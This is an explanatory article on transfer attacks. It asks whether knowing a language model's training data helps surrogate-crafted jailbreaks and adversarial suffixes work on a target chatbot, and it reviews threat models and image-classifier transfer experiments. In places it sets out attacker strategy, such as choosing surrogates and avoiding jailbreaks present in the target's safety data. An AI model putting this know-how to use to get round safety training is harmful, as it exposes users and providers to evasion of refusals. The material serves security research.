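# Does Knowing a Language Model's Training Data Make Transfer Attacks Stronger?

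## What is a transfer attack, and what can an attacker know about the target's training data?

A transfer attack is an attack that someone develops on one machine-learning model and uses against another. The attacker usually cannot inspect the model they want to attack, called the target model. For example, a company may offer a chatbot through a website but keep the model itself on its own servers. The attacker therefore takes a second model that they can inspect, called the surrogate model (some papers call it the source or substitute model), searches for an input that makes it go wrong, and tries that input on the target, where it sometimes works too. Many people assume that a transfer attack works better when both models learned from the same text, and that knowing the target's training data therefore gives an attacker an advantage. Whether they are right depends on what "the same text"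 and "works better" mean, since each can mean several things.

### An example with spam filters

Spammers have long disguised the words that filters associate with junk mail and added words from legitimate mail, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues note in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which describes work from 2013. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and flags the message if the total is above zero. "Free" and "cruise" have a weight of +2 each, so an advertisement with both words scores 4 and the filter flags it. "Agenda", "minutes" and "invoice" have a weight of −1.5 each. If the sender adds those three words, the total drops to −0.5 and the advertisement reaches the inbox.

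A second company has a filter trained on its own mail. It gives "free" a weight of +1.5, "cruise" +2.5, "agenda" −2, "minutes" −1 and "invoice" −1.5. The padded advertisement again scores −0.5, so it gets past this filter too, even though the sender worked only with the first filter and never saw the second one's weights. A third company receives many fake invoices, so its filter gives "invoice" a weight of +1 but otherwise matches the second. The advertisement scores 2 there and goes to the spam folder.

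*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition for classifiers, in which an altered input that the surrogate mislabels transfers if the target mislabels it too. The requirement that the surrogate mislabel the input complicates counting successes.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A chatbot's developer worries less about wrong labels than about answers the model should have refused to give. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is the user. People write many jailbreaks by hand, as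 stories or role-plays. An adversarial suffix is instead a string, often meaningless to people, that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. The search often needs access to the model's internals, which makes suffixes natural candidates for transfer. In 2023, researchers found suffixes on openly released models that also worked on commercial chatbots.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, as scored by a stated judge. A model that picks its words partly at random can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 responses from each model to each prompt. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, labels each response as a refusal or not, and the prompt's score is the share of coherent responses that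 are not refusals. This is a fairly generous measure of success, because a response can avoid refusing and still be useless. People do not always agree on what counts as a refusal either. When two of the paper's authors independently labelled 1,200 responses, their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Training data at each stage

Unlike a spam filter, which has one training set, a language model has several, because developers train it in stages and use different data at each stage.

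In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but it trains on requests paired with answers that the developer considers ideal. These examples are far fewer than those used in pretraining and of much higher quality. Preference optimisation then trains the model on comparisons, each of which contains two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, the developers trained a separate reward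 model on such comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to steer the assistant towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

A model learns to refuse mostly in post-training. Chang and colleagues, who follow a published recipe called Tülu 3, add examples from three public safety datasets during supervised fine-tuning. An attacker could therefore have the target's entire pretraining corpus without any of the examples that taught it to refuse. Post-training data can also contain the attacks themselves. The Tülu 3 safety data include jailbreaks that people had used in the wild, and they overlapped with some prompts in public jailbreak benchmarks, which Chang and colleagues had to remove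 before testing. An attacker who knew that a jailbreak was in the target's safety data would have a good reason to try a different one, and this use of data knowledge is separate from building a surrogate.

### What two models can have in common

When somebody says that two models "have the same training", any of the following may be what they mean.

| What the models share | What that means | What can still differ |
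|---|---|---|
| Documents | Both learned from the same texts, item for item, in whole or in part | Starting weights, the order of the texts, all of post-training |
| Sources or recipe | Both developers collected text from the same places, perhaps with the same filtering, deduplication and mixing choices | Which individual documents each one ended up with |
| Trained weights | Both models are copies of one pretraining run that went through separate post-training | Only what happened after the copies parted |
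| Post-training data | Both saw the same example conversations or comparisons | The whole pretraining corpus |
| One model's outputs | One model learned from text that the other generated, or both learned from a third model's text | The original corpus, which the second developer may never have seen |
| Tokenizer or architecture | Both cut text into tokens in the same way, or have the same arrangement of layers | All of the data |

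Knowing a dataset's sources is different from knowing its documents. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) built pairs of image datasets for simple tasks such as telling cats from dogs, one from Google's image search and one from Bing's. The datasets in each pair contain the same sort of picture but are separate collections. Two developers who both filter the public web may likewise end up with similar but separate collections. Chang and colleagues use "data recipe" more strictly, to mean one particular released corpus together with its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices, so two of their models with the same recipe also draw on the same corpus.

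Two copies of one base model have the same pretraining documents, tokenizer and architecture, because they were one model until post-training. But two models can share a corpus without sharing weights. A pretraining run starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, and changing the number that fixes both (the seed) produces different weights from the same data. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models*, a survey by Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022), reports that attacks transfer more readily between models built from the same pretrained model. That may well be right, but it is a claim about shared weights, so it cannot show that two models with separate weights and a common corpus would behave the same way.

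Models that one company releases under one name often match on nearly all the rows in the table, so we can't tell from good transfer between them which row is responsible. Finding out requires holding some rows fixed while changing another. Chang and colleagues did this with 150 small models, all given the same safety post-training data. Some pairs share a pretraining run, some share only a data recipe, and some share neither.

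### From full access to none

Security researchers have long classified attackers by what they know, and have included training data since early on. Biggio and colleagues name five things an attacker may know: the training set "or part of it", how the system turns an email or file into features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, and the target's responses to inputs the attacker chooses. They build two scenarios from these.

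Write *g*(*x*) for the score that a malware or spam detector gives to an input *x*, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained detector and can compute *g*. Starting from a malicious input *x*⁰, the attacker looks for

minimum over *x* of *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*_max,

where *d* measures how much the attacker has changed the input and *d*_max is the most change that still leaves it useful. An attacker with limited knowledge has neither the detector nor its training set, and so cannot compute *g*. This attacker collects a surrogate dataset from the same distribution (the same kinds of message in the same proportions, though not the same messages), trains a surrogate on it, and minimises the surrogate's score *ĝ*(*x*) instead. Everything now hangs on whether *ĝ* is close to *g* at the point where the search stops.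 Biggio and colleagues warn that it may not be if the search wanders into regions where there was little training data, because nothing there holds either function in place. They also suggest that the attacker label the surrogate dataset with the target's own answers where possible, which moves the attacker from sharing data towards sharing outputs.

The basic search under perfect knowledge never uses the training set. The attacker already has *g*, and the data were only ever a route to it. So knowledge of the data is chiefly worth something to an attacker who lacks the weights. (It keeps some value even for the others: Biggio and colleagues add an optional term that uses samples of legitimate data to hold the search in well-populated regions.)

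Later work divides the middle ground more finely. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the learned parameters. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) propose the FAIL scheme, which stands for Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change, so it concerns power more than knowledge. Instances covers the overlap between the training examples available to the attacker and those the victim used. Here an analyst asks whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known part is enough to train a decent classifier. If it is not, the surrogate may have gaps that the victim's model lacks, and the attacker will find weaknesses in those gaps that the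 target does not have. An attacker with poor data may therefore overestimate how well the attack will work.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists two separate attacks, one with a surrogate trained on the target's exact training set and one with a surrogate trained on similar reference data. Alecci and colleagues instead classify attacks by whether attacker and victim match on dataset source, architecture and class balance (the number of examples per label). This gives eight cases, and except in the case of full access, the attacker does not know which one applies. The researchers created this scheme partly because most earlier studies had given attacker and victim the same dataset.

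In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues keep the familiar labels for what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries. Gray-box covers everything in between, and Vassilev and colleagues refer to the scheme of Suciu and colleagues for that range. In one of their gray-box examples, the attacker has the model and its parameters but not the training data. They also mention the common assumption that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training set. They apply the same three levels to generative models.

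The labels fit language models a little awkwardly. If a company releases a model's weights but keeps its corpus secret, outsiders are gray-box attackers under the NIST definitions, although they can run the strongest searches directly on that model. "Instances" also has to cover at least three datasets, one for each stage of training, and an attacker may know any of them without knowing the others. Someone who obtains a spam filter's training set can train a surrogate in an afternoon, but someone who obtains the list of documents behind a large language model still has to pay for a pretraining run or find an existing model trained on similar data.

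### How often a model breaks, and on which inputs

Suppose a surrogate and a target each break on 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts, so the attack success rate is 40% for both. If they break on the same 40 prompts, all of the surrogate's successes transfer to the target. If the two sets are independent, about 16 prompts will be in both by chance, so about 40% of the surrogate's successes transfer. If the sets don't overlap, none transfer. The target's attack success rate is 40% in all three cases, so an attacker can't tell from it whether the surrogate helped.

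If a weaker target breaks on 90 of the 100 prompts, only ten fail on it, so at least 30 of the 40 that work on the surrogate must also work on the target. A transfer rate of 75% would then be the lowest possible, and worse than the 90% expected from choosing prompts at random.

The usual measure in the literature on image classifiers mixes the two quantities. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as *Q*/*P*, where *P* is the number of inputs that fool the surrogate and *Q* the number of those that fool the target as well. This rises when the two models have the same weak spots, and it rises just as readily when the target is weak everywhere. (In the same survey's list of terms, "fooling rate" is simply the percentage of images that the target gets wrong, which is the other quantity.)

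Chang and colleagues measure how often a model breaks separately from which prompts break it. For the first, they average the model's non-refusal rates over all the jailbreak prompts. For the second, they list each model's rates prompt by prompt as a profile and compute the correlation between two models' profiles. Overall weakness doesn't affect this correlation, since a model that breaks exactly half as often as another on every prompt still correlates with it perfectly. But the correlation does include agreement unrelated to training history. Nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and give way to the strongest jailbreaks, so any two profiles will correlate to some degree. A high correlation therefore means little until one compares it with the correlation between models that share less of their training history. In these experiments, the choice of data recipe made a considerable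 difference to how often a model broke and a small difference to which prompts broke it.

The most important quantity for an attacker depends on how many tries the target allows. If the attacker can easily make many attempts and nobody is watching, a long list of prompts and a weak target are enough, and the surrogate hardly matters. But if the provider blocks an account after a few suspicious requests, the attacker needs the surrogate to identify the right prompt in advance, so the overlap matters most.

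## Why would a shared corpus make attacks transfer?

The argument for the common assumption goes roughly like this:

1. An attack works by exploiting patterns that the surrogate learned from its training data.
2. Models trained on the same data learn the same patterns.
3. Post-training leaves those patterns in place.
4. So an attack that works on the surrogate will also work on a target trained on the same data.

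People usually give this argument in a shorter form. In 2023, researchers found that one adversarial suffix could work on several companies' chatbots. A GDELT Project blog post, *What Universal Automated Adversarial LLM Attacks Tell Us*, then suggested overlapping web-scale training data as a possible reason. It also suggested a rival explanation, that competing companies quietly train on or copy from one another's models, but had no measurements for either. The premises of the longer argument fail in different ways, so we have to examine them separately to see whether it is any better than the short one.

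### Do attacks exploit patterns in the data?

The best evidence comes from image classifiers. A change to a picture that is too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier is responding to patterns that people can't see but that really do predict the label. Many had previously regarded these failures as bugs that better training would remove.

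Their definitions are for a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

which means that on average it points towards the right label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

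E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful but non-robust feature passes the usefulness test for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness test for every γ ≥ 0. The fine texture of fur might be one, since it could be a good sign that a photograph shows a cat, but changing each pixel by a few brightness levels would reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier learns non-robust features along with robust ones.

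To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly until the classifier put it in a different class, and relabeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". Then they trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In the strictest version, all pictures from one class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what a person could see would get the ordinary photographs wrong. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, it was right 64.4% of the time. It could only have learned the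 correct answers from the tiny alterations, so these must have contained patterns that also hold in real photographs.

Accuracy was higher (63.3% and 87.9%) when the researchers picked the wrong class at random for each picture, but sturdy features may have contributed to those figures. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations can carry faint traces of sturdy features, and attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to them. The strict version doesn't have this problem, because there the sturdy features point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile features are truly useful at all.

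If attacks flip fragile features, and two classifiers have learned the same ones, then an attack on one should work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on mislabelled pictures made with a single classifier, a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to ordinary classifiers of that architecture. All five trained on the same pictures but learned different amounts from them, so the data can't fully explain transfer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they write that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures and that they never meant to blame the dataset alone.

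Ilyas and colleagues treat the fragile features as properties of the data distribution, and they expect classifiers trained on independent samples from it to learn similar ones. Their account therefore supports collecting data from the target's sources, but it gives no particular reason to want the target's own documents.

### Attacks that exploit something else

Some attacks exploit only quirks of the model they target. An ordinary attack alters a picture in whatever direction most raises the target classifier's score for a wrong class. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) added the condition that ten other classifiers must still label the picture correctly. These classifiers shared the target's architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The resulting attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained classifier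 that was not used in the search only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. With a different limit on the size of the change, these transfer rates were 1.7% and 82.5%. Nakkiran also repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with the new attacks. Accuracy on real photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks, so the alterations contained almost nothing that generalises.

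Engstrom and colleagues reply that this supports their explanation of transfer, since the attacks without useful features are the ones that fail to transfer. That seems right. But both sides also agree that a classifier has some weaknesses that come from its own training run and aren't reproduced by another run on the same pictures, which is awkward for the argument about shared data. Even the ordinary attacks failed on the new classifier almost half the time under one of the two limits, although it had the same training data and architecture as the original.

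A second example from Nakkiran may suggest that the exact training examples matter, not only their source. The task is to distinguish black squares from white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in each pixel, but a network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, failed on changes of 0.01. If two networks fit the same wrong labels, they might become vulnerable to the same small changes, though Nakkiran reports no test of this.

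### How much of an attack carries over

For small changes we can calculate how much of an attack survives the move from surrogate to target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss ℓ(*x*), a number that is higher when the model does worse on the input *x*. Its gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change to *x* raises the loss fastest. For a small change δ,

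ℓ(*x* + δ) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + δ · ∇ℓ(*x*).

The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ and uses the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂ in its place. If the change may have length ε at most, the best choice is δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖. Putting this into the approximation gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target, the attacker would get ε ‖∇ℓ‖. So cos θ is the fraction of the full-access effect that carries over. At 1 the surrogate is as good as the target itself, at 0 the attack does nothing, and below 0 it makes the target more accurate.

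The length of ∇ℓ depends only on the target, and measures how fragile the target is in general. An attacker's choice of surrogate, including what data to train it on, enters only through the cosine. (Larger changes bring a further complication, because the search may settle in a spot peculiar to the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's loss varies when they retrain it on fresh samples of the same kind. Simpler surrogates varied less, and attacks on them transferred better.)

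Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained surrogates on data they had altered in four standard ways, such as blending pairs of pictures, while the target learned from unaltered data. All four alterations lowered the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients, generally by more when the alteration was stronger, and transfer got worse. Their formula for the minimum chance of transfer includes a penalty proportional to √(2 − 2*S*), where *S* is the lowest cosine similarity anywhere in the data. So different training data can make gradients less similar, but it doesn't follow that identical data make them similar.

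The calculation suits images better than text. Replacing one token with another is a discrete change, so the cosine is at best a rough guide for adversarial suffixes. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't use gradients at all.

### An example with two features

Suppose a spam filter scores each message as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is how suspicious the sender looks and *x*₂ is how suspicious the wording looks. It flags the message if the score is positive. In the training data, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, with junk messages at (1, 1) and legitimate ones at (−1, −1). Training pushes the score toward 4 for junk messages and −4 for legitimate ones.

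Any two weights that add up to 4 do this perfectly. The pair a filter ends up with depends on its starting weights. Standard training (gradient descent on the squared error) changes each weight in proportion to its feature. The two features are always equal, so both weights move by the same amount and the difference between them never changes.

An attacker takes a junk message at (1, 1) and may change it by a total length of 1.5. The best attack on the surrogate moves it to about (0.53, −0.42), mostly by cleaning up the wording. Two possible targets learned from the same data:

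| Filter | Starting weights | Final weights | Cosine with surrogate | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 | −0.74 |
| Target with a similar start | (0, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.98 | 4 | −0.27 |
| Target with a different start | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.60 | 4 | 1.15 |

The attack gets past the target with the similar start but fails on the one with the different start, although all three filters classify the training data perfectly. The filter with weights (3, 1) is no more robust than the surrogate, because an attacker with direct access could also lower its score to −0.74 by changing mainly the sender instead of the wording.

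An attacker who distrusts the surrogate can do better by lowering both features equally. A change of the same length puts the message at about (−0.06, −0.06), where every filter whose weights add up to 4 gives it a score of −0.24. This attack needs only the average junk message and the average legitimate one, not a surrogate. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) give conditions on the data under which attacks of this kind work on simple classifiers and transfer to more complex ones.

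The reverse is possible too. Making the sender look worse by 2.1 and the wording better by 2.1 gives (3.1, −1.1), which scores −0.2 on the surrogate but 1.9 and 8.2 on the two targets. Like Nakkiran's construction, this change exploits only what remains in the surrogate from its starting weights.

Adding a single training message at (1, 0), with a desired score of 1, leaves (1, 3) as the only weights that fit all the data. Every run then ends at those weights, and every attack transfers in full. Two models trained on the same data will therefore share a weakness if the data determine how a model must behave on the input the attack produces. The original training set did not determine this, because it had no message in which sender and wording disagreed, and the attack produced such a message.

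### Do real models leave as much room?

A large network has far more weights than the toy filter, so it can fit the same data in more ways. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings that two training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about individual inputs. In their own 25-recipe experiment, the correlation between two models' jailbreak profiles was 0.984 for copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data recipe, and 0.779 for runs on different recipes.

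But in practice, networks learn only some of the solutions available to them. Tramèr and colleagues found, on average, about 44 independent directions in which they could push a handwritten digit to make a network misread it. About 25 of these also fooled a second network with a different number of layers. They also measured how far they had to push a digit in the direction of the attack before it crossed a network's boundary between right and wrong answers. The distance averaged 1.64 for the surrogate, and a second network's boundary differed from it by only 0.32, so an attack that goes a little further than necessary will usually cross both.

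Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They searched for a single alteration that would work on twenty pictures, and it worked about as well, or slightly worse, on classifiers not used in the search. Nakkiran's ordinary attacks, each made for a single picture, lost more of their effectiveness on other classifiers. An alteration that must work on many pictures may have to rely on patterns that other runs also learn, but this is only a guess because the settings differ in other ways.

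A shared corpus does not guarantee that attacks transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit dataset on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear model and a slightly more complex, quadratic one, though both were vulnerable.

### Models trained on different data may converge anyway

Attacks might also transfer without shared data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are becoming more alike in their representations, the internal encodings they give to inputs. As vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that all of these models are approaching one statistical model of reality. If their weaknesses also became more alike, an attacker would need a capable surrogate, and the target's corpus would hardly matter.

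Much of the dispute since then has been about measurement. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that using larger models and combining scores over many layers both inflate the usual similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with what shuffled data would give. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), global measures of similarity mostly stopped rising with model size after the correction. Models still agreed more and more about which items are close neighbours, though not about the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the global trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

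Others doubt that similarity scores reflect learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity scale), so some of the similarity must come from architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. The finding that models agree about neighbours looks fairly secure, but the rest is unsettled.

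This may matter less than one might think to someone who attacks with text. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that give the same output for every input but encode inputs differently, with one encoding a rotated version of the other. Any change to the input affects both networks identically, but a change made directly to the internal encoding transfers only in proportion to a cosine. For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, that cosine averages zero and has a typical size of √(2/(π*H*)), or less than 2% when *H* is 2,048. The researchers found much the same in real language models when they optimised strings of numbers to feed in place of word encodings. These strings broke the model they were made for and mostly did nothing to others.

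So two models can have quite different representations and still break on the same text. They can also agree about which sentences are similar and disagree about which requests to refuse. Convergence would make transfer between models with different corpora less surprising, but it wouldn't guarantee it. (The calculation by Gupta and colleagues doesn't rescue the claim about shared data either. It begins with two networks that already compute the same function, and that similar training data would produce such networks is their intuition, not something they prove.)

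### What survives post-training

This argument is enough for an image classifier. But a chatbot learns to refuse mostly in post-training, so its base model has no settled boundary between refusing and answering for a jailbreak to cross. The premise that post-training leaves old patterns in place must therefore mean, more specifically, that post-training builds refusal out of patterns from pretraining, and that gaps in the refusals result from those patterns.

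Chang and colleagues have some evidence for this. Mostly the same prompts broke a model after they reshuffled the post-training examples. They also replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. Copies of one pretraining run were still more alike than separate runs on the same data, by 0.178 in correlation, compared with 0.175 under the original safety data. Something from pretraining therefore survives post-training, but it reflects a particular run, which mixes the effects of the corpus, the starting weights and the order of the documents. The models were also small, and a commercial developer may change its models far more after pretraining.

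In one test, this premise held even under adversarial training, which might be expected to weaken it most. When Tramèr and colleagues included adversarial examples in the training of their target digit classifier, the gap between the two networks' boundaries rose from 0.32 to 0.63, which was too little to stop an attack that could move a digit by 5.

### What each version predicts

The argument now comes in several versions, and they disagree about what should happen when a researcher retrains the target and changes one thing.

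| What determines the weaknesses | New run on the same documents | New documents from the same sources | Documents from different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact documents | Transfer stays high | Transfer falls | Transfer falls further |
| Patterns common to the sources, as Ilyas and colleagues propose | Transfer stays high | Transfer stays high | Transfer falls |
| Mostly the run, because many solutions fit the data | Transfer falls | Transfer falls about as much | Transfer falls about as much, or slightly more |
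| A common end point that capable models approach | Transfer stays high | Transfer stays high | Transfer stays high if both models are capable enough |

In principle, a researcher can easily change only the run by keeping the documents and choosing another seed. Changing only the data is harder, because training on a new corpus is also a new run, which ends at different weights even if it starts from the same ones. The researcher therefore has to measure the drop in transfer from a new run alone and subtract it from the total drop. Suppose that 90% of attacks transfer between two copies of one run, 70% between separate runs on the same documents, and 65% between runs on different documents. Without the 70% figure, the data would seem to account for the whole 25-point drop, when 20 of those points appear without any change to the data.

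## What happened when researchers varied data overlap between classifiers?

Researchers first studied data overlap in image classifiers. The experiments in this section date from 2013 to 2023 and don't involve current language models. They are still useful because researchers can train dozens of small classifiers from scratch and choose the exact training images for each, which would be far too expensive with large language models.

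### Attacks transfer without shared examples

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, credit Szegedy and colleagues (2013) with discovering transfer between neural networks. Szegedy's team trained some networks on the same pictures from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and others on subsets with no pictures in common. They then altered pictures until one network misread them. The altered pictures were also unusually hard for the other networks, and the researchers were most surprised that this held even for networks trained on different pictures.

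Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They split MNIST's 50,000 training pictures into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained five kinds of classifier on each set, which gave 25 models. For each model, they altered 10,000 pictures that none of the models had trained on and counted how many the other models of the same kind also misread. With logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values, the share misread was above 94% for every pair of models. With neural networks it was at least 49%. Attacks also transferred within each of the other three kinds (decision trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers), though less well.

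Attacks can transfer between two models that have no training examples in common. We can't tell from Papernot and colleagues' results whether shared examples would have improved transfer, because the researchers didn't train two models of the same kind on the same 10,000 pictures.

Comparing Papernot and colleagues' transfer rates with those from other papers doesn't isolate the effect of data overlap either. Katzir and Elovici also attacked neural networks on MNIST, and gave the surrogate and target exactly the same training data and architecture. On average, only 8% of their attacks transferred. They searched for altered images that were barely on the wrong side of the surrogate's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues used a much blunter attack, with a perturbation setting of 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This difference in attacks probably explains why transfer rates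 appear higher with separate data than with identical data.

### Sharing examples and sharing a distribution

The five sets of digit images did not overlap, but they came from one collection and so shared a distribution. An attacker can get data from the target's distribution far more easily than the target's own examples. For example, anyone can collect spam that resembles what a company receives, but they would need access to the company's archive to train on the same messages.

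Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) suspect in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that transfer looks easier in research than it would be in practice, because researchers usually test it between models trained on the same public benchmark.

The researchers' own attacker had neither the target's training examples nor its labels. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of ImageNet categories, so a surrogate might be trained on house cats while the target was trained only on big cats. They first showed the target ordinary pictures from the surrogate's categories and recorded its answers. If it labelled many house cats as big cats, they altered other pictures so that the surrogate classified them as house cats, hoping the target would label them as big cats. This worked reliably for a variety of categories, and for some categories when the target was trained on Places365,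 a separate collection of pictures of places. The attacker still needed some access to the target, because it had to send a few pictures in advance.

Alecci and colleagues describe even looser cases, in which changes worked out on paintings, cartoons or medical images also fool classifiers of ordinary photographs. The data still matter, though. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) examined classifiers that read signals from body-worn sensors. Attacks transferred better to targets that also classified the surrogate's test data well, a sign, according to the paper, that the two had learned similar features. Transfer was poor when the features were less similar.

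However, an attacker may not have to match the target's data very closely. Zhang and colleagues propose that a surrogate trained on ordinary data will align better with targets in general than one trained on altered data, even if the targets were trained on other data.

### Varying the overlap directly

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, describe their work as the first study of how the degree of overlap affects transfer. The simplest way to vary overlap, training the surrogate on larger and larger parts of the target's dataset, would also give the surrogate more data, which alone might make it better.

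To avoid this, Richards and colleagues trained each model on half of the data. Suppose there are 100 pictures. At 0% overlap, the surrogate gets 50 of them and the target gets the other 50. At 50% overlap, they share 25 pictures and each gets another 25 of its own. At 100% overlap, both get the same 50. Each training set stays the same size throughout, and the two models are trained separately even at 100% overlap.

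The researchers varied category overlap separately from data overlap. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, and each model learned 50 of them, some or all of which could be the same for both models. The percentage of shared data refers only to pictures within the shared categories. The researchers tested five levels of each kind of overlap, for 25 combinations. They trained a new surrogate and a new target for each combination, repeated everything five times and averaged the results, so CIFAR-100 alone required 250 models.

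The researchers measured an attack's success by how much it lowered the target's accuracy. If the target labels 80% of ordinary test pictures correctly but only 45% of altered ones, the attack's success is 35 percentage points. The correlations between overlap and success were as follows:

| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared data | Correlation of success with shared categories |
|---|---|---|
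| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

More shared data went with more successful attacks on three of the four datasets, and the relationship was strong on two. On CIFAR-10 it ran the other way, and attacks did better with no pictures in common than with all of them in common. Richards and colleagues say that they can't explain this. (A correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, so even 0.82 doesn't tell an attacker how many points of success to expect from more data.)

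The strong correlations on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet suggest that the individual training images mattered, not only their distribution, because both models learned from the same dataset even at 0% overlap.

One possible reason is the length of training. The networks went through the data 10 times for Fashion-MNIST and 20 times for CIFAR-10, but 200 times for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. After 200 passes, a network may have fitted accidental details of particular pictures, and a second network would pick up the same details only if it trained on the same pictures. But CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet also have many more categories, which might be the reason instead. Richards and colleagues didn't vary the number of passes by itself, so this explanation is a guess.

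### Why the results were so uneven

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more from run to run when the two models had fewer categories in common. This is a problem for the attacker Richards and colleagues describe, who can't send test queries and gets only one attempt, which may turn out much worse than the average. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, though. The researchers tested attacks only on shared categories, so when there were few of these, the results depended heavily on which ones were randomly chosen.

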